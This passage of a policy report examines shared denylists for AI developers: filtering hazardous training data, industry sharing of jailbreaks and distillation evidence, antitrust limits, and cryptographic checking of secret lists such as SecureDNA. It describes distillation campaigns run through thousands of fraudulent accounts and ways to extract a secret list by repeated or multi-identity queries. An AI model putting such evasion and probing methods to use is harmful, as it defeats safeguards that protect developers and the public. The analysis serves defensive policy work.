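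The cuts doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but removed only about a sixth of its gain over its predecessor. Moonshot's stated aim was only to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that on three simulated networks the released model matched a closed Anthropic model from June. That result is consistent with Moonshot's aim, but the model available for download still has a great deal of hacking ability.

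DeepSeek's score shows the limits of acting alone. Moonshot gave up some performance, but anyone who wanted a more capable hacking model could still download V4.1-Flash, the strongest open option.

### Copies, combinations and lost research

A dataset is far easier to alter than a company or even a model. Someone can convert the files, translate the text, or mix a few thousand records into a larger collection. Perceptual hashes work quite well for altered images, but text and biological sequences need other measures of similarity. With their widest filter, Maiwald and colleagues removed both viral proteins and non-viral proteins that closely resembled them. Any such rule needs a similarity cut-off, and a looser cut-off removes more harmless material.

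*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) points out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so dropping whole documents loses good data. Excluding a whole domain, as under the Chinese standard, loses even more.

Listing a dataset does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. LAION asked users to stop using the old version and delete it, but could not check that they had. According to The Decoder, people with modified copies can compare them with Re-LAION-5B and delete whatever LAION took out. This helps only those who want to comply. Thiel's report recommended withdrawing models trained on the old data where feasible. Runway later removed one such model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). By then the model had been public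 for almost two years.

Datasets that are harmless alone can also become dangerous in combination. In Bloomfield and colleagues' scheme, the genetic sequences of a human virus are at level 1, but the same sequences with data on how each variant behaves are at level 3. If one archive holds the sequences and another holds the data on behavior, a list that grades each dataset separately could miss the risk of combining them. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a harder case, because much of its hacking skill apparently came from learning to program well, and no list could exclude the training data for that without excluding most code.

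Restrictions can considerably hinder legitimate research. A model that is bad at predicting viral mutations is also less useful for designing vaccines. Scientists seeking human genetic data from the US National Institutes of Health can wait months for a committee's decision, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite complaints that some refusals seem arbitrary. A wrongly flagged user could lose access in the middle of a project. During an epidemic, delays lead to more deaths. Vaccine developers began work within days after scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. The proposal would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, but that helps only if officials can lift them almost immediately.

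### What a common list would need

Developers would first have to agree on what an entry refers to. Suppose a laboratory produces 50,000 measurements linking variants of a human virus to their transmissibility. As with models, developers would need to specify the exact version as well as the name. They would also have to specify how many matching records make another collection a copy, and whether the restriction covers summaries of the data and models trained on it. The entry would need to cover training tasks too, since Moonshot had to remove those as well as text.

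Each entry should also give its category and grade. A developer could then adopt every entry for child abuse images, restrict level 3 virus data to approved researchers, and ignore entries that reflect another country's political rules. Without categories, the developer would have to accept or reject the whole list.

A public list of the most dangerous data could help malicious readers find that data. Child-protection organisations limit this risk by giving vetted companies hashes rather than images. Cryptographic methods could also let developers check for matches without seeing the entries.

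An independent body would have to decide what goes on the list. The Pathogen Data Board is a reasonable model for biology, but no comparable body exists for cyberattack data. Defenders learn from much of the same material as attackers, so any board would find it hard to list a textbook on software flaws without harming the people who fix those flaws.

Wide participation matters more for data than for most other entries, because one open archive or one developer that ignores the list can supply everyone else. Bloomfield and colleagues think their scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. Participants would also need some evidence that the exclusions were worthwhile. Moonshot's comparison of versions trained with and without the excluded data is a useful precedent, although an outside evaluator should run such comparisons.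 A full second training run would be far too expensive for most large models, but developers could compare smaller models or, as Moonshot did, make the comparison at a later stage of training.

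## How competing AI developers share entries

A developer usually sees a suspicious account long before any official does, and could warn other developers within hours. But US antitrust law treats competitors much more harshly for agreeing to turn a customer away than for exchanging facts.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, every member firm had signed a voluntary agreement by March 2025 to share information about risks specific to the most advanced models. The forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three categories:

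- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data;
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorized access to a model or manipulate it, with "potential threat actors" among the examples;
- capabilities of concern, such as helping to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

Only the threats category could produce anything like a list of actors. A vulnerability entry describes a technique, so a recipient can fix its own model without knowing who used the technique.

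Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, and only for nine purposes that the Frontier Model Forum listed in a May 2026 brief. These include building profiles of threat actors, improving systems that detect unauthorized access, and preparing incident response plans. None mentions refusing a customer. A member could presumably use a shared warning to find an account and then close it under its own terms of service, but the forum is not known to require any member to exclude anyone. The text of the agreement is not public, and Felstead (2025) noted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that few details were available about how the sharing works.

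In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. They had also used the agreement to develop test datasets and guidance for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve harmless or harmful purposes. In May the forum was still working on plans to admit other developers. It has not published how many entries members have shared, how many named an actor, or how many turned out to be wrong, so outsiders cannot verify its claim that the first year went well.

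The forum has also begun to standardize how members describe jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the forum proposed a severity scale in November, modelled on the one security teams use for software flaws. The scale accounts for how much a jailbreak lets an attacker do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. No comparable public scale exists for entries about customers, where a poor label could do more harm.

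### Sharing evidence of distillation

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) is the best public account of what a warning about an actor might contain. It breaks down the more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, that the company attributed to three Chinese developers in February.

| Developer | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence linking it to the accounts |
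|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding politically sensitive topics | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

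The accounts averaged nearly 700 exchanges each, a number a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic found the campaigns by looking for patterns across accounts, such as variations on one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent synchronized traffic.

In some cases, Anthropic was helped to identify who was distilling its models by other companies that had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Sharing can therefore make accusations more accurate as well as faster. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. A distiller that can switch models in a day can probably switch developers almost as quickly, so a warning that takes a week to arrive will be of little use.

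Anthropic published its conclusions but not the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accused. The joint advisory that three US security agencies issued in September supports the main accusation. But a developer that received only the name "MiniMax" would be relying on a rival's judgement. If it received the prompts and payment patterns, it could look for them in its own logs.

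Anthropic was already sharing technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and authorities in February. By April, it was sharing information with OpenAI and Google through the forum to detect adversarial distillation, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, declined to comment on the effort but said his division monitored such matters (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

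Chris Meserole, the forum's executive director, told a House subcommittee in June that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation. They had not discussed how to counter it because of antitrust concerns, according to the transcript in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. So at that point the forum was helping members recognize distillers, but each member decided alone how to respond.

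### Two older industry systems

Other industries have shared entries for much longer. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded in 2017, runs a database of terrorist images and videos. A member that finds such material can add its hash, usually a perceptual one, with a label such as recruitment material or graphic violence. Other members can search their own platforms for matches, but each decides under its own rules whether to remove a post.

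GIFCT at first tied most entries to groups on the United Nations sanctions list. This gave companies with different definitions of terrorism a common starting point but left out most far-right violence. GIFCT widened its criteria after the 2019 attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, when members shared hashes for more than 800 visually distinct versions of the attacker's video.

Mastercard's list of terminated merchants, known as MATCH, is much closer to a shared denylist. If a bank that processes card payments drops a merchant for one of about a dozen reasons, such as excessive fraud or money laundering, it must add the merchant to the list within five days. These banks must also check the list before signing a new merchant. Mastercard allows them to accept a listed merchant, but many refuse. Entries normally last five years. Mastercard does not verify them itself.

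| | GIFCT database | Mastercard's merchant list | Frontier Model Forum exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| How an entry starts | A member adds a hash voluntarily | A bank must report a merchant it dropped for a listed reason | A member shares information voluntarily |
| Label | Type of content | Reason code | One of three broad categories; a severity scale for jailbreaks proposed |
| Use | Each member applies its own rules | Every bank must check, but may still accept the merchant | Nine permitted safety and security purposes |
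| Correction | Members can dispute a label | The bank that made the entry can ask to remove it | No public procedure |

AI developers would benefit from copying the reason codes. Codes that distinguish "false identity" from "broke the terms on training" would let a recipient act on the first and ignore the second. Developers should be more careful about copying the duty to report. A bank that must report a merchant within days has little reason to wait for the merchant's explanation, and a bank that later reads the entry may treat the code as a finding of guilt.

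GIFCT's approach is safer for entries about people and companies because a match only starts a review. But information about accounts goes out of date quickly, while a hash of a video stays useful for years. A listed internet address may belong to an innocent customer a month later. A distiller's pattern of prompts lasts longer, but more legitimate users will match it. Entries about accounts should therefore expire unless someone renews them with new evidence.

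### When shared refusals become a boycott

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts treat some of these agreements, including price fixing, as automatically illegal, or "illegal per se". They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harm, as Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*.

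A group boycott, an agreement among competitors not to deal with someone, can fall under either test. Since a 1985 decision involving a cooperative of office-supply shops, the Supreme Court has reserved automatic condemnation mainly for groups that have market power or control something a rival needs to compete. Some businesses might need access to the strongest AI models to compete. Open-weight models are a partial substitute, but in mid-2026 they were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber capabilities, according to figures from Britain's AI Security Institute cited in Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*.

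If AI developers jointly refused to serve everyone they accused of distillation, their refusal would closely resemble a much older boycott. In the 1930s, members of the Fashion Originators' Guild of America refused to sell dresses to shops that stocked copies of their designs. The guild kept track of the offending shops and ran its own tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy. In 1941 the Supreme Court upheld an order against the boycott, holding that it was unlawful even if the copying was itself illegal. AI developers would have to explain why their case was different. National security might be a better reason than protecting dress designs, but courts have not settled whether it would be enough.

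In 1925 the Court had been much more lenient towards cement makers who warned each other about customers with unpaid bills and about builders who ordered more cement than their construction contracts entitled them to. It found no violation, partly because the makers had not agreed on what to do with the information.

A hypothetical reseller shows how these two cases might apply. Developer A finds 200 of the reseller's accounts sending suspicious prompts and gives developers B and C the technical details. B finds 40 similar accounts, investigates them and closes 31. C finds a few but decides that they belong to a testing firm and leaves them open. This looks like the cement case. If the three had instead promised that a ban by one would lead to a ban by all, the arrangement would look much more like the dress guild's, and C would have had to close the testing firm's accounts.

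Identical decisions alone do not prove an agreement, because companies with the same evidence may reach the same conclusion separately. A court would look for more, such as messages asking C to close its accounts or complaints when it did not. Each developer should therefore record why it refused a customer. The forum should also not ask members whether they acted on a warning, although this makes it harder to learn which warnings were accurate.

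### What US law protects now

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from antitrust liability when they exchange "cyber threat indicators" or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. It does not permit boycotts or exchanges of customer lists, and its definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes acts that "solely" violate consumer terms of service. The exemption therefore more clearly covers a developer that shares evidence of stolen credentials than one that reports an openly registered user for training a model on the answers of the developer's own model.

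Felstead sees some merit in applying the act to AI safety research but recommends an explicit exemption because the act's scope is uncertain. In February 2026 Congress renewed the act only through the end of September, according to Cybersecurity Dive, so any protection after that depends on another renewal.

The antitrust agencies have also left a gap in their guidance. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) withdrew their 2000 general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, but kept a 2014 statement that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information. On 23 February 2026, the day Anthropic published its accusations, the agencies asked the public whether they should issue new guidance on collaboration.

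The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked them to protect work on AI safety and security. It argued that the 2014 statement deals mainly with technical details such as internet addresses and does not adequately cover newer problems such as jailbreaks. It also cited a proposal by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, to withhold protection from agreements to divide up customers and from access rules that exclude others without a technical or investment-based reason. A denylist agreed between developers could easily count as such an access rule if they could not explain each entry.

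The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). By early August they had issued nothing specific to AI security. New guidance would reassure in-house lawyers, but it would not stop customers or state governments from suing.

### The case for a safe harbour

In Just Security, Tim Schnabel and Dan Crane argue for a safe harbour, a rule that protects specified conduct from legal liability. They say engineers need to contact their counterparts at other companies quickly, but antitrust advice depends on the facts and takes time. A company can ask the Justice Department to review a plan in advance, but this often takes months. In June, Meserole also asked Congress for clearer guidance on antitrust and on export controls.

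Schnabel and Crane helped develop the idea behind the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a bill that Senators Schiff and Banks (2026) introduced on 23 July. The bill would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about specified AI security risks, including distillation by Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean entities that seriously threatens national security. It would also protect companies that agree to delay or limit the release, deployment or use of AI to reduce those risks, if they first notify the Justice Department.

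A company relying on either protection would have to prove that it acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of its conduct served another purpose. The Justice Department could still seek a court order if joint action was likely to increase the risks overall. Companies receiving information would also need internal controls on how they use it.

The bill explicitly excludes boycotting from its protection for exchanging information, but not from its protection for agreements to limit the "use" of AI. Developers might argue that jointly refusing a named customer is one way to limit use and is therefore protected, as long as they notify the department first. The notice would be confidential, so the customer might never learn of it. Congress could settle the question by applying the exclusion to both protections. If it wants to allow joint refusals of state-backed distillers,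 it should say so and require notice to the refused party.

Unlike the 2015 act, the bill also does not name customer lists among the exchanges it excludes. This may be deliberate, because developers cannot easily share evidence about suspicious accounts without revealing something about their customers. Still, it would be safer to let developers share details of suspected accounts but not of their other customers. This bill will also lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends.

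How much developers need such a law depends on what they want to do together. A developer already has a strong reason to close an account that is copying its model. Its main problem is finding the account, which requires evidence from competitors rather than a promise that they will act. Protecting the exchange of evidence would therefore bring most of the benefit against distillation. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, goes further and argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes already allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

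Schnabel and Crane's best example of the need for agreement is a staggered release. If three developers have equally capable models and two limit access to trusted partners, a distiller can copy the third developer's model. Coordination would help, but antitrust lawyers worry about it because it would also restrict what customers can buy.

### How incumbents could use a list

Critics suspect that the largest AI companies want protection from competition as well as from distillers. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at the same time (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary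 Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*).

Most of this criticism concerns a broad exemption for agreements to slow AI development. The administration has been friendlier to cooperation against distillation, and a White House memo in April promised to help companies coordinate against it. But a shared list would let incumbents target individual competitors more precisely than a general slowdown would. Suppose a startup trains a small customer-service model on a large model's answers, openly and under its own name, and that large model's developer considers this a breach of its terms. If the developer shares the startup's name as a threat actor, the startup could lose access to several suppliers that also compete with it.

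The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* distinguishes harmful copying from distillation that a developer has authorized. This distinction protects the developer's partners but not the startup in the example, which has no authorization even though its model may be harmless. Requiring evidence of deception would reduce the danger, as it would with the two bills on model extraction. In testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) recommended measures, such as sharing threat intelligence and monitoring for misuse, that also help against other threats. Entries written with those threats in mind would be less useful against an ordinary rival.

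### Who is left out

The forum's exchange does not include any startup or SpaceXAI, which develops Grok. Just Security notes that smaller companies have fewer lawyers to tell them which contacts are safe. Developers outside the exchange have no say in what counts as a threat, and they miss warnings that could protect their models. A distiller that loses access to a member's model can try one of theirs instead.

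Small developers have been left out of other discussions too. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely excluded from a preview of the White House's framework for reviewing advanced models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight and hope to launch it by early 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). Setting standards is different from excluding customers, but the same few companies would have a large influence over both.

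An AI information-sharing and analysis centre could bring in more of the industry. Banks, electricity companies and other sectors already have such centres, where members report threats and staff pass on warnings, often without naming the victim. The White House's AI Action Plan recommended one for AI in July 2025. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked better channels for sharing threats and incidents second among AI security priorities for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

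A centre could employ its own analysts to check evidence before circulating a name, so that no developer could put a competitor on the list by itself. The analysts could remove commercial details and label each entry with its reason and an expiry date. Smaller developers could pay lower fees and have seats on the board. The centre would cost more than the forum's exchange and probably be slower, so urgent technical warnings might have to go out before the analysts had confirmed who was responsible.

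Wider membership would also make leaks more likely. A distiller could join through a subsidiary and learn which of its accounts other members had noticed. The centre could give new members only general advice on detection until it has checked who owns them, and then share live indicators.

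## Checking a list without revealing its contents

If AI developers set up an information-sharing centre, members would need to check accounts, prompts or files against a common list that the centre might not want them to read. Cryptographic methods for checking a list without reading it have existed for more than twenty years, and a DNA screening system already uses one.

### Reasons for secrecy

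A list of dangerous gene sequences, or of prompts that get an AI model to help with weapons, is partly a guide to misuse. In *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), Baum, Berlips and colleagues worry that putting newly discovered viruses on a public screening list would mark them as credible threats. A public list also reveals what it leaves out, so someone trying to evade it can order something slightly different.

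Publishing a list of suspects warns the guilty, so a distiller that finds its accounts on the list will open new ones. It may also defame the innocent, and a testing firm listed by mistake may lose customers before it can reply. Checking the list can expose the developer's own data, because uploading customer records to look for matches reveals who its customers are. This may break privacy law, and competitors would want the information.

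### Why hashing names is weak protection

Sharing hashes instead of names works well for long, unpredictable files, because nobody can try every possible file. But there are few enough phone numbers, internet addresses and surnames that an attacker can hash them all and look up each hash on the list.

Hagen, Weinert and colleagues, in *Contact Discovery in Mobile Messengers*, counted about 118 billion possible mobile phone numbers worldwide and hashed all of them in under 150 seconds on a consumer graphics card. At that speed, hashing all 4.3 billion possible addresses in IPv4, the older and still common internet address system, would take less than six seconds. Names are even easier to hash in full. Australians use fewer than 400,000 surnames, according to *Options for encoding names for data linking* (2018), and most countries' company registers are also small enough.

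The FTC warned companies in 2024 not to treat hashed personal data as anonymous. It had brought a case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service that sent hashed email addresses to Facebook. The agency alleged that BetterHelp knew Facebook would undo the hashing and learn who had sought counselling.

*FLAIM*, a paper on a framework for anonymizing network logs, points out that a keyed hash, which mixes a secret key into each entry, stops outsiders from building a table that matches hashes to entries. But two developers comparing entries would both need the key, so either could still reverse the other's hashes.

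### Private set intersection

Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries they have in common without showing each other the rest. In its simplest form, each party masks its entries with its own secret number. *Assessing Disease Exposure Risk with Location Data* (2020) proposed this version for checking whether a phone's owner had crossed paths with infected people.

Suppose developer A wants to know which of its suspicious internet addresses are also on developer B's list. They agree on a hash function H that turns any address into an element of a mathematical group, here a set of numbers they can multiply together. In a suitable group, raising a number to a power is easy, but working out which power someone used is impractical.

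1. A chooses a secret number a, computes H(x)^a for each of its addresses x, and sends the results to B.
2. B chooses a secret number b, raises each value it received to the power b, and returns the results in the same order.
3. B also computes H(y)^b for each of its own addresses y and sends these to A in random order.
4. A raises B's values to the power a and looks for matches.

The order of the two powers makes no difference:

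(H(x)^a)^b = H(x)^(ab) = (H(x)^b)^a

If A and B hold the same address, its doubly masked values are therefore identical. Different addresses practically never produce matching values. A cannot hash every possible address and compare the results with B's masked list, because that would require b.

In an example with tiny numbers, A's secret is 5 and B's is 7, and both parties keep only the remainder after dividing by 47. A holds addresses P and Q, and B holds Q and R.

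| Address | Hash | After the owner's secret power | After the other party's secret power |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, held by A | 2 | 32 | 7 |
| Q, held by A | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Q, held by B | 3 | 25 | 12 |
| R, held by B | 6 | 4 | 37 |

Only 12 appears on both sides, so A learns that B also holds Q. Anyone could guess secrets this small, but real systems use groups with more than 10^75 elements.

### What still leaks

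At the end, A knows which of its addresses are on B's list. In the usual version, each party also learns the size of the other's list, according to *DP-PSI* (2022). If B's list suddenly grew, A could infer that B had discovered a new campaign.

A much bigger problem is that A chooses what to submit. If A submits all 4.3 billion IPv4 addresses, it learns B's entire list without breaking any cryptography. Hagen and colleagues showed that such probing is practical by looking up every US mobile number on the messaging service Signal, and a tenth of them on WhatsApp. The WhatsApp search found 5 million active accounts in 34 days, according to *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025).

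Some versions of these checks reveal only the number of matches, but a member can still identify the matches by querying repeatedly. Suppose a member has 1,024 accounts and one is on the list. It can submit half of them, see whether the count is zero or one, and keep halving the group that contains the match until it finds the account after ten queries. Guo, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, used a more sophisticated attack on simulated COVID-19 contact tracing and identified about 26 infected patients' tokens in 135 runs.

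Limiting the number of queries protects the list as a whole better than it protects individual entries. A member allowed to check 100,000 addresses a day would need almost 118 years to try every IPv4 address. But under the same limit, a distiller that had joined through a subsidiary could check 24,000 of its own accounts, about as many as Anthropic reported in February, in under six hours.

*Beyond the Output* (Raguso, Falzon and colleagues, 2026) warns that attackers can also get round such limits by registering under several identities. The system could require members to commit in advance to a fixed set of entries, or it could add random errors to its answers, but the paper finds that neither stops every attack. A centre would therefore still have to vet its members and investigate unusual queries.

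### How SecureDNA checks orders

SecureDNA, a free system run by a Swiss foundation, lets companies that make custom DNA for laboratories check orders for dangerous sequences without showing the orders to the foundation or being able to read the hazard database. The database covers pathogens and toxins on the US, EU, Chinese and Australia Group control lists, along with other viruses that infect humans. Entries carry regional tags so that each company can follow local rules.

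The company's software cuts an order into short overlapping pieces, some only 30 DNA letters long. There are about 10^18 possible pieces of that length. At the speed Hagen and colleagues reached, a thousand graphics cards could hash them all in about 17 days, so ordinary hashes would not keep the database secret. An attacker checking for a particular virus would need to hash only that virus's pieces, which would take almost no time.

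SecureDNA therefore gives the secret key to neither side. The company hashes each piece x with a function M, similar to H above, masks the result with a random number r, and sends M(x)^r to separate computers called keyservers. The keyservers apply the secret key k and return M(x)^(rk). The company removes its mask, which leaves M(x)^k, and sends that to the database, which holds the hazards in the same form. The keyservers never see the order, and they can limit how many pieces a company checks. Each keyserver holds only a share of the key. In a design with five keyservers, any three can process a request together, but anyone who obtained two shares would learn nothing about the key.

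Baum and colleagues, who built the system, tested it on 67 million DNA letters from more than 150,000 genes and shorter strands that companies in the United States, Europe and China had made for customers. A check took less time than loading most web pages. The prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run and could screen 10 billion letters a year. It flagged 0.91 percent of the genes for attention and refused 0.41 percent.

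Baum and colleagues report no random false alarms, since every refused gene came from a listed hazard or a close relative. Nearly two in five refusals were for genes from the relatives. Almost all of these related viruses can cause disease in people or animals, but a scientist with a legitimate reason to study one might still call the refusal a false positive.

Missed hazards are harder to measure. SecureDNA looks for exact matches, so its developers add mutated versions of each hazard that they expect to remain dangerous. To test this approach, they protected nine stretches of a virus that infects bacteria and invited a team to attack each with up to 21,000 mutants. *Random adversarial threshold search enables automated DNA screening* estimates from the results that a test database would block 99.999 percent of functional attacks, but this extrapolates from a bacterial virus to human pathogens.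 Baum and colleagues also expect AI tools that design new proteins to gradually weaken the system.

The US screening framework, as summarized by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, instead defined dangerous sequences by published government lists. Until October 2026, it told companies to check orders in stretches of 200 letters, using whatever software they chose. Publishing the lists lets anyone object to an entry, but it also shows evaders what is on them. Conventional similarity searches also produce many harmless matches that experts have to review, while SecureDNA can usually answer automatically.

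The case for keeping SecureDNA's list secret is weaker than the design suggests. All the entries in the 2024 prototype concerned publicly known hazards. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025) reports that the SecureDNA team later said secrecy of the database was not very important, partly for this reason. Secrecy matters most for newly discovered hazards and for the choice of mutants, because an evader who knew which mutants were in the database could order a different one. So far, there is more evidence that the system can protect customers' orders than that it can protect a secret list.

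### What would carry over to AI

The method would suit entries about AI accounts fairly well, because a card number or internet address either matches or doesn't. These identifiers are easy to guess, so developers would need keyservers like SecureDNA's rather than ordinary hashes. Five developers could each run one, and processing a query would require any three of the five. No single developer could read the whole list, but three acting together could, and so could a government that compelled three of them. Running some of the keyservers in different countries would reduce the risk of government compulsion.

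Prompts are much harder to check because private set intersection finds only exact matches, and a distiller can reword a question without changing its purpose. A mutated virus often stops working, which limits how many variants SecureDNA has to list, but there is no similar limit on rewording a prompt.

*BinaryShield* (2025) instead compares approximate fingerprints. An AI service removes personal data from a suspicious prompt, converts it to a string of bits, and flips some of them at random before sharing it. It keeps each bit with probability

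p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

where α sets the balance between privacy and accuracy. At α = 2, the service keeps about 88 percent of the bits. If two services receive the same prompt and flip bits independently, their fingerprints will agree on about 79 percent of the bits, compared with about half for two unrelated strings of random bits. That is a clear difference if the string is long. But innocent users may ask similar questions, so a match should only start a review.

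For datasets, developers could cut text into overlapping passages and check each one, as SecureDNA does with DNA. This would find copied passages even inside a larger collection, but would miss translations and paraphrases. SecureDNA's software processes about 1,100 DNA letters a second on one processor core. At the same speed, with one passage per token, checking a dataset of 10 trillion tokens would take 10,000 cores about 11 days. Query limits would also be almost useless, since such a large check would look much like an attempt to read the list. Checking a sample of passages would be more practical.

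This process cannot check for dangerous capabilities. Developers have to test whether a model can help design a pathogen, for example, rather than match that description against a list.

### Tiered access

Some people have good reasons to be exempt from a restriction, so SecureDNA lets a laboratory's biosafety officer sign a digital exemption that names the hazards the laboratory may order. A scientist submits the exemption with the order and proves their identity with a physical security key or one-time code. The system notifies the head of the laboratory, the biosafety officer and the institution's legal contact. An exemption for ordinary influenza does not cover the sequences unique to the 1918 pandemic strain.

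AI developers could give a security-testing firm a similar exemption for particular kinds of prompts. This would be safer than exempting the whole account, because an exemption for work on software flaws would not also give the firm access to help with biology.

The centre could publish the list's criteria and categories but show the entries and evidence only to its analysts and outside auditors. Vetted developers could check for matches and would see the reason code of any entry they matched.

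### Auditing a secret list

Auditors can test a secret list without reading it by submitting cases to which they already know the answer. NIST, the US standards agency, sent test sequences to makers of DNA screening tools without telling them which were dangerous. Every tool flagged more than 95 percent of the dangerous sequences, according to Signature Science's *Inter-Tool Analysis of a NIST Dataset*. But a test like this will not find an entry that nobody thinks to try, such as a rival that one developer added to the list on weak evidence.

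Some auditors therefore have to see the entries and the evidence. If they draw 300 entries at random and find good evidence for every one, they can be 95 percent confident that less than about 1 percent of the list lacks such evidence. They also need to know that their copy is the list members use. The centre could publish a hash of each version, with a long random value mixed in to prevent guessing, and the auditors could check their copy against it. SecureDNA's database signs a dated receipt for each order, recording how many pieces it checked and against which version. A developer could use similar receipts to prove that it had screened a customer.

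Secrecy also means that fewer people look for mistakes. Sherman and colleagues examined SecureDNA's public code and found that its servers could not verify which company was sending a query. An attacker who controlled one keyserver could pose as an honest company and use up that company's quota to probe the database. The researchers considered the risk low, and the SecureDNA team fixed the flaw with about five lines of code. But the team said its main defence against such probing was monitoring software that is not public, so the researchers could not check how well it works.

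Mistakes about suspects are also easier to find when the accusations are public. Anyone could see that the security agencies' September advisory listed a freely downloadable OpenAI model among those that Moonshot had distilled. In a secret list, that error might have gone unnoticed for years, and a listed company would also have to answer evidence it could not see. The centre could reduce these problems by publishing how many entries it adds, corrects and removes. Once old entries no longer reveal anything useful to evaders, it could also release them to researchers, who could check how many of the accusations were right.

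## False positives and how sharing spreads them

A company that checks its customers against a shared list can refuse the wrong person even if every entry on the list is accurate.

A wrong entry names someone who should not be on the list, such as a testing firm that a developer has mistaken for a distiller. A wrong match connects a correct entry to somebody else, often a person with the same name. A match can also be correct but harmless, for example when a laboratory orders DNA from a listed virus that it has permission to study. Better evidence prevents wrong entries and better identifiers prevent wrong matches, but someone has to look at the circumstances to recognize a harmless match.

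### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose an AI developer has 10 million accounts, of which 1,000 are malicious. Its detector catches 95 percent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the rest. It therefore flags 950 malicious accounts and about 10,000 innocent ones, so under 9 percent of the flagged accounts are malicious. False flags outnumber true ones despite the low error rate because there are almost 10,000 innocent accounts for every malicious one.

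Writing the calculation in odds makes it easier to see what a second detector would add:

odds after a flag = odds before it × (catch rate / false-flag rate)

The detector is 950 times as likely to flag a malicious account as an innocent one (0.95 / 0.001). A flag therefore raises the odds that an account is malicious from 1:9,999 to about 1:10.5. A second detector with the same rates would multiply the odds by another 950, to about 90:1, if its mistakes were unrelated to the first detector's. If the developer acted only when both detectors flagged an account, it would refuse about 900 malicious accounts and 10 innocent ones. About 99 percent of its refusals would be right, but it would catch only about 90 percent of the malicious accounts instead of 95.

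Two developers' detectors are unlikely to be that independent. They may have learned from the same examples of distillation, or rely on the same supplier's ratings of internet addresses. The same innocent behaviour may also trigger both. For example, a firm that compares AI models sends the same test questions to every developer, often in the same week, so if one developer finds it suspicious, the others probably will too.

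The table covers different rates at which the second detector repeats the first one's mistakes. In each case, the second detector is assumed to confirm 95 percent of the malicious accounts that the first one caught.

| Share of the first detector's false flags that the second repeats | Innocent accounts that both flag | Malicious share of accounts that both flag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (fully independent) | 10 | 99% |
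| 1% | 100 | 90% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 15% |

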